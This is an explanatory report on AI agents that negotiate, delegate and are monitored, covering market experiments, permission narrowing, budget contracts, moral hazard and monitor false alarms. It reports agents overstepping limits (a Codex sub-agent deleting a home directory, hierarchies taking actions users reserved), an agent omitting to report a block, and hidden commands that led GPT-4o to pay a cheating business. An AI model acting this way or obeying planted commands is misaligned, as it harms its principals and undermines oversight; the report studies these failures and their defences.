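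Much of the trouble came from agents accepting the first proposal they received, which they did in 60% to 100% of cases. Most models almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A translation supplier in such a market would gain more from a faster server than from better translators. Some businesses also put fake awards or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but the hidden commands often led GPT-4o to send all its payments to the cheating business. These are models from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a market designer has to check for both first-proposal bias and manipulation.

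Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real people and real goods. In December 2025, 69 employees each got $100 to spend and told Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and at what prices. Their agents then bargained in a chat channel without asking anyone to approve a deal. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then met to swap the goods.

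Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person's agent was equally likely to run on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus closed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect.

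So the stronger model got better deals here, although the price estimates may be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at choosing trading partners. The pattern was less consistent in the Microsoft market, where long lists worsened GPT-5's results far more than those of the older GPT-4o.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. This is a problem for mediated negotiation, which relies on the principals' approval as its last safeguard, because principals can judge the proposal in front of them but can't see what a better agent would have obtained.

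### Will cheap bargaining create many new bargains?

Transaction costs are the money, time and effort needed to find a partner, agree on terms and enforce them. Ronald Coase argued that if these costs were zero, people would reach every deal that benefits both sides. Optimists expect AI agents to bring these costs much closer to zero.

Suppose a shop would pay up to $150 to have a ten-page leaflet translated, and a translator could do it for $90. The deal would create $60 of value. If each side has to spend an hour of staff time, worth $40, finding the other and settling terms, the $80 cost exceeds the gain and the leaflet stays untranslated. If two agents can handle the search and negotiation for $1 each, $58 of the gain remains. Bansal and colleagues point out that a business may not list every option on its website, and that few customers will phone to ask, but an agent can ask at almost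 no cost.

Project Deal offers some support. The agents found buyers for things that had been sitting in closets, and 46% of the participants Anthropic asked said they would pay for such a service. But Anthropic had given the employees money to spend and didn't run a comparison market in which they traded without agents, so nobody knows how many of the 186 deals would have happened anyway.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out the strongest version of the claim, since private information blocks some good deals even when bargaining is free. Easier bargaining may also create new problems. If asking for a quote is free, every buyer can ask 300 suppliers, and agents then have to write and read all the replies. The Microsoft agents did worse when they had more businesses to consider, so buyers could lose part of the saving by choosing badly. Competing suppliers could also use easier bargaining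 to agree on higher prices.

Inequality between agents is a weaker objection to this particular claim. The owner of the broken bike did worse with $38 than with $65, but presumably still preferred the money to the bike. A weak agent can lose its principal much of the gain from a new bargain and still leave the principal better off than with no bargain. The inequality matters more for deals people would have made anyway, where a weak agent only makes the terms worse.

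The optimists' case is weakest on enforcement. Agents have made it cheaper to find partners and haggle, but someone still has to check the work. If the shop pays a bilingual reader $40 to check the leaflet, only $18 of the original $60 is left, and a single dispute could cost more than several such deals bring in. The claim is therefore most convincing for small, standard jobs whose results are easy to check. The $10,000 contract is less likely to be a new bargain, because two companies would probably have negotiated it without agents. Haggling is also a small part of what can go wrong with it.

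## Handing over tasks with limited authority

Once the two agents have agreed on 1,000 pages for $10,000, the supplier's agent needs access to the buyer's files, and it will soon seek to pass 400 of the pages to another party. Splitting the job into 600 and 400 pages is decomposition. It becomes delegation when the other party accepts the 400 pages along with authority (it may open the files), responsibility (it has to produce a translation) and accountability (its principal answers for bad pages). These three don't always match. A subcontractor's agent with a password to the whole folder has more authority than its job requires, and if nobody recorded who hired it, nobody is accountable for its work.

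*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from this distinction and sets out a design for delegation among AI agents and humans. It reports no experiments, so most of the evidence on whether such a design would work comes from other researchers.

### Choosing what to delegate, and to whom

The framework lists eleven properties of a task. Three of them decide most of what follows:

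- Criticality is how much harm a failure would do. A mistranslated safety warning matters more than a clumsy sentence in a brochure.
- Verifiability is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result.
- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. The buyer can throw away a bad draft, but it can't easily recall 50,000 printed manuals.

For routine, reversible work, an agent could hold standing permissions, and if it failed, software could give the task to another agent. Where a failure would be serious and permanent, Tomašev and colleagues want the agent to get access just before the task, often after a human approves, and lose it when the task ends. If the agent fails at such a task, the work should stop or a human should step in.

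Verifiability matters even earlier, when the delegator decides what to hand over. Under a rule called contract-first decomposition, it may delegate a task only if it can check the outcome precisely. Otherwise it must split the task further until each piece matches an available check. "Translate this manual well" fails this test. The buyer's agent could split off the parts that software can check, such as whether all the pages are there, every number matches the original and technical terms follow the glossary. A bilingual reader would judge the rest. The two sides also agree beforehand on what evidence will count, and an agent that can't supply it must decline the job.

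Tomašev and colleagues doubt that central registries of agents can grow large enough, so they prefer markets where delegators advertise tasks and agents or humans bid on them. Each bid would include a price, a duration, a privacy guarantee, a deposit and an expiry date. The delegator need not choose the cheapest bid, since it also weighs speed, privacy and the risk of failure. The contract should protect the bidder too, with compensation if the delegator cancels and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events.

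*The Contract Net* (Smith, 1977) introduced bidding among programs, and *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) gave the full specification. One computer, the manager, announces a task. Computers that could do it send bids, the manager awards the contract, and the winner reports back when it has finished. A winner can also split its task and become the manager for the parts, so the design already allowed chains of subcontractors. Smith demonstrated it on distributed sensing, in which sensors in different places contribute to one picture.

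Smith's computers were all parts of one problem solver, so they had no reason to lie in a bid. But a translation company's agent can win a contract by promising delivery on Friday, then deliver the following Wednesday. The newer design uses deposits and certificates to deal with such bidders.

If collecting bids and drawing up terms costs $15, auctioning a single $10 page makes no sense, but the same $15 is trivial for a 400-page job. Tomašev and colleagues therefore set a "complexity floor", below which an agent skips the procedure and just does the task. To fall below the floor, a task should be short, predictable and harmless if it goes wrong. One line giving the dose of a medicine is short, but it wouldn't qualify because a mistake could hurt someone.

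### Permissions that can only shrink

In July 2026 the AI investor Matt Shumer asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to clean up a project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the files in his home directory, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, as explaining that such deletions happened mostly when users gave the agent full access to the computer without a protective sandbox. Sottiaux said the model tried to set up a temporary folder, confused it with the home folder and deleted the home folder by mistake. In eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, another user, Joey Kudish, blamed the hand-over, saying that a sub-agent had received a wrong or incomplete path. Under either explanation, the sub-agent could delete files that its task did not involve.

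Privilege attenuation is meant to prevent this. A delegatee may pass on only a subset of the authority it holds, ideally no more than the next task needs. The supplier's agent can share the 400 pages but not the buyer's accounts, because it has no access to those itself.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes two ways to do this with access credentials. In the first, the supplier's agent asks the buyer's authorisation server for a weaker credential and gives that to the subcontractor's agent. The second works without contacting the server, using credentials called Macaroons or Biscuits that any holder can narrow. With a Macaroon, the steps are these:

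1. The buyer's file server writes "read the source folder until Friday" and computes a signature for this text with a secret key.
2. The supplier's agent adds the line "pages 601 to 1,000 only, until Wednesday". Software combines this line with the old signature to compute a new one, and the supplier's agent passes on the text with only the new signature.
3. The subcontractor's agent presents both to the file server. The server repeats the computation with its secret key, and opens the file only if the signature matches and the request satisfies every line.

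The subcontractor's agent can add more restrictions for its own helpers. It can't delete the supplier's line, because it would need the old signature, which can't practically be computed from the new one. Only the server can check a Macaroon, since only it has the secret key. Biscuits avoid this limitation by using public-key signatures.

Nothing here forces the supplier's agent to add the restriction, so it could carelessly hand over its own credential. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure therefore computes the narrower permission, which includes only what the delegator holds and the delegatee's role also allows. The infrastructure also tracks six ceilings that can only fall along the chain, including the chain's length, the number of irreversible effects and the computing cost. This is feasible inside one company, but a buyer has no such control over the supplier's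 systems. The buyer can still write limits into the first credential. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes several suitable limits, such as a maximum number of further hand-overs or a requirement that several principals approve.

The simplest way to end a permission is to let it expire. To end one early, the server has to refuse the supplier's credential and every credential derived from it. This gets complicated if the buyer has also hired the subcontractor directly, say to translate an index. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that can cut a single link in a chain of authority and let a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent chain supports it. Tomašev and colleagues also propose automatically cancelling credentials along a whole chain when an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, though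 a false alarm could then stop a lot of legitimate work.

Credentials control access but have much less effect on what happens afterwards. Cancelling one does not erase the 400 pages already on the subcontractor's computers. An outsider can also trick an agent into misusing a valid credential, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Narrow permissions don't prevent the trick, but they limit the damage.

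### Liability firebreaks

By default in the framework, each party answers to whoever hired it. The buyer claims compensation from the supplier, who then claims it from the subcontractor. In a chain of six or seven agents, a claim may have to pass through many contracts before it reaches the party that caused the loss, and a user can't be expected to inspect every agent in the chain.

A liability firebreak is a point in the chain, fixed in advance by contract, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Suppose there is a firebreak at the supplier. If its agent accepts liability, the supplier owes the buyer $4,000 for 400 useless pages even if the subcontractor has disappeared with its $3,000. If the agent doesn't, the buyer's staff must decide whether to risk using a subcontractor.

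An AI agent can't owe a debt itself, so its acceptance of liability is worth something only if the supplier is bound by it (a matter for agency law) and can pay. The second option, asking a human for approval, can fail because people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Tomašev and colleagues warn of this, and of putting a human in the chain merely to absorb the blame. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks. This seems right, since a firebreak at every hand-over would mostly teach people to approve requests automatically.

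### Budgets that have to add up

Two agents in a research system once spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, and their owners found out from a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, open with this case and propose a contract that limits what an agent may consume. They write it as *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ). The supplier's contract with the subcontractor might look like this:

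| Part | Meaning | For the 400 pages |
|---|---|---|
| *I* | What the agent receives | Pages 601 to 1,000 and the glossary |
| *O* | Form and minimum quality of the result | 400 pages in the original layout |
| *S* | Tools and skills it may use | Translation software, but no payments |
| *R* | Resources it may consume | $3,000 |
| *T* | Start and duration | Five days from Monday |
| Φ | Conditions for success | All pages present, all numbers correct |
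| Ψ | Events that end the contract anyway | Money or time runs out, or the supplier cancels |

For chains of delegation, Ye and Tan add what they call a conservation law, under which sub-budgets can't add up to more than the parent budget. Say the supplier keeps $2,000 of its $10,000 and gives its agent $8,000 to spend. The agent allots $3,000 to the subcontractor and $4,500 to the work on the other 600 pages. The total is $7,500, so the split is allowed and $500 remains. If the subcontractor had insisted on $3,600, the total would have been $8,100 and the software would have rejected the split. The same rule applies to the subcontractor, which can't promise its own helpers more than $3,000 altogether.

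Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10% to 15% in reserve, which here would be $800 to $1,200, so a reserve of $500 is rather small. But money that one agent doesn't use returns to the pool. If the 600 pages cost only $4,200, the supplier's agent has $800 available for unexpected costs.

They ran four experiments with small Gemini 2.5 models. They took many of their measurements in tokens, the short pieces of text that providers use to count and bill for model usage.

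| Experiment | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 70 programming problems; one agent writes code, another tests it | 3,461 tokens per problem with contracts, 34,606 without; 52.9% solved with contracts, 60.0% without |
| Research | 50 topics; a researcher, an analyst and a reporter work in sequence | Sub-budgets never exceeded the total; quality varied less with contracts |
| Crisis messages | 24 urgent scenarios, one agent each | 23% fewer tokens with contracts, at similar quality |
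| Logic puzzles | 50 puzzles under three contracts with different time and reasoning limits | 70% solved under the tightest contract, 76% under the middle one, 86% under the loosest |

In the code experiment, the contract allowed 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision. Without it, the agents had six rounds and no token limit. The contract reduced the standard deviation of token use from about 73,000 to about 3,200, which suggests that much of the 90% reduction in token use came from stopping a few runaway cases. The contracted agents also solved five fewer problems. That difference could be chance (*p* = 0.13), but with only 70 problems it could also be a real effect of stopping early.

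The research experiment's clean record is for allocating budgets, where failure is unlikely because software can check the sum before handing them out. Token use is harder to control, because the number of tokens a call uses is known only when the call is over. One agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the system halted it. Money is easier to control, because a payment system can refuse a transfer before it happens. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using AP2's signed payment mandates as a spending ceiling.

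Much of the gap in the puzzle results may come from the deadline rather than the amount of reasoning. Under the tightest contract, 26% of runs hit the 30-second time limit, compared with 10% that hit the 90-second limit under the loosest. The supplier would need to know roughly how long 400 pages take before it could write a sensible contract.

### How instructions get lost

Software can compare two budgets or two lists of files. Other limits are written as ordinary sentences, such as "Don't publish anything until our lawyer has approved it", and an agent can easily drop or soften them when it rewrites the task for its subordinates.

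*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads to forbidden actions, using 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. In one, the agents had to check and prepare a batch of payments without issuing them. The tasks involved no attackers or misleading documents. Agents working alone took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. Teams in which managing agents split up the work and handed it down did so in 11.7%, although they also completed more tasks (97.1%, against about 86% for single agents). The rate of reserved actions was 2.7% with one level of managers and 19.8% with three.

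In the tests by Xu and colleagues, more than 70% of the losses occurred at the first hand-over, whether the hierarchy had one level or three. The deeper hierarchies mainly had more agents that could act on an instruction that was already damaged. For the translation job, this makes the wording of the first hand-over especially important. These results differ from the simple formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which illustrates an equal rate of loss at every step. If each hand-over loses 3% of the principal's intent, a chain of *k* hand-overs loses 1 − 0.97^*k*, which is about 14% for five and 26% for ten.

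The choice of models also mattered. When GPT-5.6 Sol led a team, the user's restriction often did not reach the agents doing the work. When those agents also ran on Sol, hierarchies still took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks, but when they ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. Having a strong model direct cheaper ones is an obvious way to save money but, as with the sepsis teams, testing the strong model alone would miss the problem.

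When one agent hands a task to another, a limit can become weaker even if the text still mentions it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who notes that a document needs security approval before anyone sends it. The hand-over mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document. Across 1,296 trials, the reviewer always spotted the unmet requirement. When the hand-over left the unresolved approval to the next agent, it weakened the requirement in 76.7% of cases, and a forbidden action followed in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened the requirement in 97.2% of cases, but forbidden actions followed in only 31.9%.

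These figures don't show how often ordinary hand-overs fail, because Sun and colleagues deliberately produced particular kinds of hand-over and, in their standard instructions, told the final agent not to stop for mere caveats. Their more informative result comes from repairing a set of hand-overs that had led to forbidden actions 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when they restored four facts: that the agent must stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what the agent may do meanwhile. The explicit order to stop mattered most. A hand-over form with a field for each fact would take little effort to introduce.

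Information also gets lost when agents report back. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a lead agent sent another to fetch economic data from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The second agent didn't report the block, so the lead kept repeating the request. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) found simpler failures in company workflows, where agents never handed the task over, did so in the wrong order or left out information the next agent needed.

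Xu and colleagues tested two defences against forbidden actions. The first kept a policy based on the user's original request outside the chain of agents and checked every action against it. This reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models and blocked at most 3.5% of required actions. The second, a form of privilege attenuation, had each agent pass on a policy that it could narrow but never widen. This eliminated unauthorised actions, but it blocked up to 54.5% of required ones and lowered task completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points, because the delegating agents couldn't foresee what the others would need and passed on too little authority.

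That result is evidence against letting language models guess how far to narrow a permission. It is much less relevant to a fixed limit such as "pages 601 to 1,000", which follows directly from the job. Checking against the original request also requires someone who has that request and can see the action in time. A company can arrange this for its own agents. In the translation job, the buyer's server can check requests for the buyer's files, but the buyer can't check what the subcontractor's agent does on the subcontractor's computers.

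### Tasks that nobody can specify in advance

A serious objection to contract-first decomposition is that many valuable tasks are hard to describe beforehand. Suppose the 1,000 pages are a novel. Software can check that no chapter is missing and that names are consistent, and a reader can check individual sentences for errors. None of these checks shows whether the narrator sounds like the same person on page 10 and page 900, which is a large part of what the publisher is paying for. Splitting the job into smaller pieces makes this harder to see. An agent that followed the rule strictly would have to refuse the novel or reward only the parts it could measure.

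Tomašev and colleagues leave some room for such work. They expect subjective tasks to involve a human who states preferences and gives repeated feedback, and they allow open-ended delegation, in which an agent chooses its own sub-goals. But these provisions are hard to reconcile with a rule that makes precise verification a condition of every hand-over.

The objection applies less to limits on authority, because a principal can cap what the translator may spend, read or publish without defining a good translation. The $8,000 budget works as well for a novel as for a manual. A publisher can also commission 20 pages and read them before deciding whether to order more, so it loses little if the style is wrong.

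Authority is harder to set in advance for open-ended work. An agent translating a text may discover halfway through that it needs the author's letters, which a permission written on the first day won't cover. It should then ask for permission, and the better of the two defences tested by Xu and colleagues required confirmation when an action's scope was uncertain. In the main runs, however, the researchers automatically approved every such request, so the results leave out the time a person would spend answering and the mistakes a tired person would make.

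## Monitoring agents and whole groups while they work

The buyer's file server can block the subcontractor's agent from opening the wrong page, but it can't show whether anyone has translated anything by Wednesday. To find that out, the buyer has to monitor the work while there is still time to change it. A wrong glossary takes little work to correct if someone notices it after 20 pages, but a lot if no one notices it until the final check on delivery.

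Tomašev and colleagues propose that both sides agree on the monitoring before the work starts, including how often the delegatee reports and who may see its data. They describe five choices, each with a lighter and a more intensive option. For the translation job, the options might look like this.

| Choice | Lighter option | More intensive option |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Outcome: look at finished pages | Process: follow drafts, spending and methods |
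| Observation | Indirect: watch for new files in a shared folder | Direct: ask the supplier's agent for its status |
| Transparency | Black-box: see only what goes in and what comes out | White-box: read the agent's reasoning and memory |
| Privacy | Open: the supplier hands over its drafts | Privacy-preserving: the supplier proves facts about drafts it keeps hidden |
| Reach | Immediate delegatee: monitor only the supplier | Whole chain: also get signed reports about the subcontractor |

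Checking only the finished pages takes little effort, and for a brochure it may be enough. Process monitoring makes sense for long or critical jobs, and for jobs where the method matters. For example, if the contract forbids the supplier to paste confidential pages into a public translation website, even a perfect translation won't show whether the supplier complied.

A status message such as "300 pages done" is only the agent's own claim. New files in a shared folder are better evidence that work is progressing, though they reveal little about its quality. White-box access would reveal more, but the buyer will rarely get it from another company, and the supplier may not have it either if it rents the model. Even with access, a language model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it.

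Drafts can contain personal data or reveal how the supplier works. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a program ran correctly on data that stays hidden. The supplier could use one to prove that every number in its drafts matches the original, without sending the drafts. The proof covers only what the program tests, so it works for numbers but not for style, and it takes extra computing time.

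### Monitoring the supplier's monitoring

The buyer has no contract with the subcontractor. The supplier may not even want to name it, in case the buyer hires it directly next time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest that each party monitor the one it hired and pass a signed report up the chain:

1. The subcontractor's agent signs a statement that it has delivered pages 601 to 700.
2. The supplier's agent reviews those pages and signs a report: 100 pages received, four terminology errors, $750 spent.
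3. It attaches the report and the subcontractor's statement to its next update for the buyer.
4. The buyer's agent checks the signatures and whether the reports fit together.

The buyer is now monitoring how well the supplier monitors. An independent certifier could inspect the supplier's review process, or the buyer could reread ten of the 100 pages. If those ten contain six terminology errors, the buyer has evidence about the quality of all the supplier's reports.

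This arrangement fails if the supplier's agent signs without reading. Careful review at $2 a page would cost $800 for all 400 pages, most of the $1,000 that the supplier earns on them as subcontracted work. Suppose the supplier is liable for $4,000 if the pages are useless. If it puts the chance of that at 10%, its expected loss is $400, which is too little to justify the full review. It would still be worth spending $40 to check 20 pages. That would be enough to notice if all 400 were useless, but could easily miss one wrong dose in a medical leaflet.

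The supplier and the subcontractor may also both prefer a flattering report. Baliga and Sjöström (1998), in *Decentralization and Collusion*, modelled agents who work in sequence, know things the principal doesn't and can collude. In their model, the principal therefore needs to control how the agents divide the gains. In the translation job, the buyer controls only the $10,000 total, since the supplier alone decided to pay the subcontractor $3,000.

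A more ordinary problem with long chains is that every company summarises, which can hide how serious errors are. For example, a quality score can be 0.87 whether the errors are misplaced commas or wrong doses.

### When only the total is visible

Signed reports work best when each agent's contribution is separate. Some results, such as consistent terminology across 1,000 pages, depend on everyone, so a bad result doesn't show who was careless. Economists call the resulting temptation to do less work "moral hazard in teams", after Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

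Imagine two agents who can each add $10 to a joint result, at a cost to themselves of $6. They split the total equally, and nobody can see who did what. Each agent's net gain depends on what both do:

| | The other works | The other shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Work** | $10 − $6 = $4 | $5 − $6 = −$1 |
| **Shirk** | $5 | $0 |

Working costs an agent $6 but raises its own share by only $5, so it does better by shirking whatever the other agent does. Both therefore shirk and get nothing, although each would have made $4 if both had worked.

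Suppose instead that each agent receives $10 if the total reaches $20, and nothing otherwise. If the other agent works, an agent nets $4 by working and $0 by shirking, so it does better to work. But when one agent shirks, the team still produces $10, and somebody outside the team has to keep it. If the agents could divide that $10, the payoffs would again be those in the table above.

*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof that no rule for sharing the whole output can avoid this. Because nobody knows who shirked, the rule must cut everyone's share by enough to deter each agent. In the example, each agent must lose at least $6 when the total falls, or $12 together, but the total falls by only $10. If effort had cost each agent $4, an equal split would have worked. The general proof concerns effort that agents can adjust gradually. At the efficient level, the last bit of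 effort costs as much as it adds to output, so an agent that receives only a share of that addition stops too early.

Holmstrom concluded that a principal's job includes supervising the team and, as an outsider, keeping the money when the team misses its target. He expected this to give firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among the people who do the work.

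The remedy has several weaknesses. If each agent expects the other to shirk, shirking is still the best reply, because working alone costs $6 and earns nothing. The outsider also profits when the agents fall short, so it could pay one agent $5 to shirk, which beats the $4 from working, and keep the remaining $5. If bad luck pulls the total below $20, both agents get nothing even if they both worked. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally work if the agents dislike risk.

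Better information can also solve the problem. If the principal can see each agent's contribution, it can pay for that contribution. Several measures of the joint result are sometimes enough. *Joint Production in Teams*, a CEPR discussion paper, gives a condition under which a team can share everything it produces and still work efficiently. Two agents with one kind of effort each need at least three separate measures of output, while five such agents need two.

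All of this assumes that agents care what they get. Nobody was paying the sepsis teams, so their failure was probably of a different kind. Moral hazard better describes agents that work for different companies or that were rewarded in training for a group's success. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson warns that rewarding agents in training for their apparent contribution to a group could encourage them to free-ride and claim credit for others' work.

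### Smaller teams or better supervisors

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, works out what a designer should do when a team's output becomes harder to measure. In his model, *n* identical agents each receive fixed pay plus a bonus *b* for every unit of measured team output. The measurement contains random noise with variance *G*(*n*)σ², where *G* grows faster and faster as the team gets bigger. The agents dislike uncertain pay, so the designer has to compensate them for the noise. For a given team size, the best bonus is

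*b* = *q* / (1 + *rcG*(*n*)σ²)

where *q* is the price of a unit of output, *r* is the agents' dislike of risk and *c* measures how costly effort is. More noise means a weaker bonus and less effort.

The designer can also change the size of the team. Take *G*(*n*) = *n*² and *rc*σ² = 1/16, which makes four agents the best number, and let the variance of the noise quadruple:

| | Agents | Bonus | Profit (index) |
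|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | *q*/2 | 100 |
| Noisier, same team | 4 | *q*/5 | 40 |
| Noisier, best team size | 2 | *q*/2 | 50 |

Cutting the team to two returns the bonus exactly to its original level. Ray proves that this happens whenever *G* is a power of *n*. With other functions the bonus changes, but by less than in a team of fixed size. *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) reached a related result for human workers, that small teams allow more efficient contracts when an employer sees only joint output.

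Ray then adds a supervisor agent with interests of its own. Its pay also depends on measured output, so it has a reason to spend effort on making the measurement more accurate, which also makes the workers' pay less uncertain. Such a supervisor is worth hiring when measurement noise is moderate. When noise is low, a simple automatic monitor is enough, and when noise is very high, the supervisor costs too much to motivate. In the model, the designer pays the supervisor a smaller bonus as measurement gets worse, because the designer also shrinks the team and a smaller team needs less supervision.

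Ray ran no experiments with AI agents, and it is unclear how well the model fits them. He suggests that an agent might avoid risk because a low payoff could exhaust its budget and shut it down. But a language model that can't reliably bid its true value in an auction may not respond to a bonus formula either. The advice to keep a team small when its output is hard to measure seems safer than the exact formulas, since it also follows from Rasmusen and Zenger's different model.

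### Decisions that are acceptable one by one

A bank can check each of its lending agents, find nothing wrong, and still turn away one group of customers far more often than another. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026), a paper from the Spanish bank Santander's AI lab, explains how this can happen.

In one example, a bank's lending agents assess two groups of applicants who are equally creditworthy on average. One group has long credit records and the other has short ones, so the bank's estimates for the second group are less certain. To be cautious, the agents reduce each estimate according to its uncertainty. Suppose they subtract 0.3 times the uncertainty and lend to anyone who scores at least 0.45. An applicant with an estimate of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.30 scores 0.51 and gets the loan. Another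 with the same estimate but an uncertainty of 0.65 scores 0.405 and doesn't. The bank checks each agent locally by testing whether applicants with the same final score get the same answer. They always do, so every agent passes.

The Santander researchers simulated 200 such agents, which were simple formulas rather than language models. All received the same signal about loan losses and grew more cautious over time. The gap in approval rates between the groups rose from 5 to 41 percentage points, though no agent failed its local check. In a second version, software monitored the gap itself. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the software reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and corrected their caution in proportion to the excess. The gap then stayed at about 5.2 points.

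A single agent with the same formula would also favour people with long records, so part of the problem is that the check was too narrow. The group matters because the shared signal pushed all 200 agents in the same direction, so no agent's leniency made up for another's caution. Monitoring was also easier than it would be in a real bank, because the software could read the exact gap without delay, while a bank would have late and incomplete data about who belongs to which group. The simulation also didn't count the cost of restricting agents.

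For wider use, de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose a measure called *M*₂, which compares what a whole population of agents is doing with what the bank expected it to do:

*M*₂ = 1 − *D*/log 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of proportions are. It ranges from 0 when they are identical, which makes *M*₂ 1, to log 2 when they have nothing in common, which makes *M*₂ 0. Suppose the bank expects its agents to approve 70% of applications, refer 20% to a person and refuse 10%, but they approve 50%, refer 20% and refuse 30%. Refusals have tripled, yet *M*₂ falls only to about 0.95, so the bank has to set its alarm threshold close to 1.

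The bank also has to choose the right categories. If two groups of equal size should both have a 70% approval rate, but one gets 90% and the other 50%, overall approvals are still 70%, so a version of *M*₂ that ignored the groups would stay at 1.

In a test of *M*₂, simulated agents chose among eight types of action, one of which was forbidden. In half of the 200 runs, their behaviour drifted, first among the permitted actions and only later towards the forbidden one. *M*₂ typically raised an alarm 65 steps before forbidden actions passed the 10% limit, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. This advantage came largely from the test's design, because the drift began with changes that only *M*₂ could detect. De la Chica Rodríguez and his co-authors acknowledge this and want field trials that compare *M*₂ with simpler statistics.

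### When nobody could have prevented the outcome

After discovering a 41-point gap, the bank would want to know who was responsible, but it may not be able to single out one agent. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap when no agent could have done so. When two or more could have, responsibility is diffuse, and each can blame the others.

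One example is clemency for prisoners on death row. In many US states, a prisoner is spared only if both the clemency board and the governor agree. If an innocent prisoner is executed after the board refuses clemency, neither is responsible by this definition. The governor couldn't have overruled the board, and the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency because the governor might have refused. Many people would still blame the board, since its refusal made the execution certain, so whether there is a gap in responsibility depends partly on how one defines it.

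The order of decisions can close a responsibility gap. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition where one woman and one man must wear the same colour. They choose separately and turn up in red, white and blue. No individual is responsible, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Bob and Charles choose first and Ann chooses last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. An agent that reads all 1,000 translated pages last, with authority to correct any term, would be in Ann's position, much like the sepsis team's programmer with authority over the whole program.

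Checking a large system for gaps is hard. One can check every combination of actions, but 30 agents with two options each already have more than a billion combinations. A formula can describe the system more compactly, but Jiang and Naumov proved that deciding from the formula whether gaps are possible is Π₃-complete, even if every agent acts only once and in a fixed order. Ruling out gaps involves three layers, because for *every* bad outcome, *some* agent must have had an action that would have prevented it against *every* later choice by the others. Unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, no method can decide this in reasonable time for all large systems.

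The Santander researchers infer that a bank can't rely on proving in advance that its agents leave no gaps. They are right about an arbitrary network of hundreds of agents, but the result concerns the hardest cases. Anyone can check the three agents in the translation job by hand, and a designer can avoid the problem by giving one agent the last word, as with Ann. People can also assign responsibility by rule. The Santander design assigns each control to a named human role, and the person in that role answers for it whether or not they could have prevented a particular outcome.

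### False alarms and limited attention

Because serious violations are rare, even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can make reviewers spend most of their time on false alarms. When Anthropic monitored one of its models at work inside the company, it found certain violations in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. At a rate of 0.01%, a million responses contain 100 violations. A monitor that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend roughly 840 hours and find fewer than one real violation per hundred alarms. If the monitor still caught 95% of violations but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless responses, the review would take about 16 hours. The easy way to lower the false-alarm rate is to make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then usually miss more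 violations.

A false alarm does more harm if software acts on it automatically. Restricting a bank's agents by mistake, for example, delays customers' loans. The alarms in the *M*₂ test went off in up to 5% of normal runs, so a bank that monitored 200 healthy loan portfolios this way might get ten false alarms each period.

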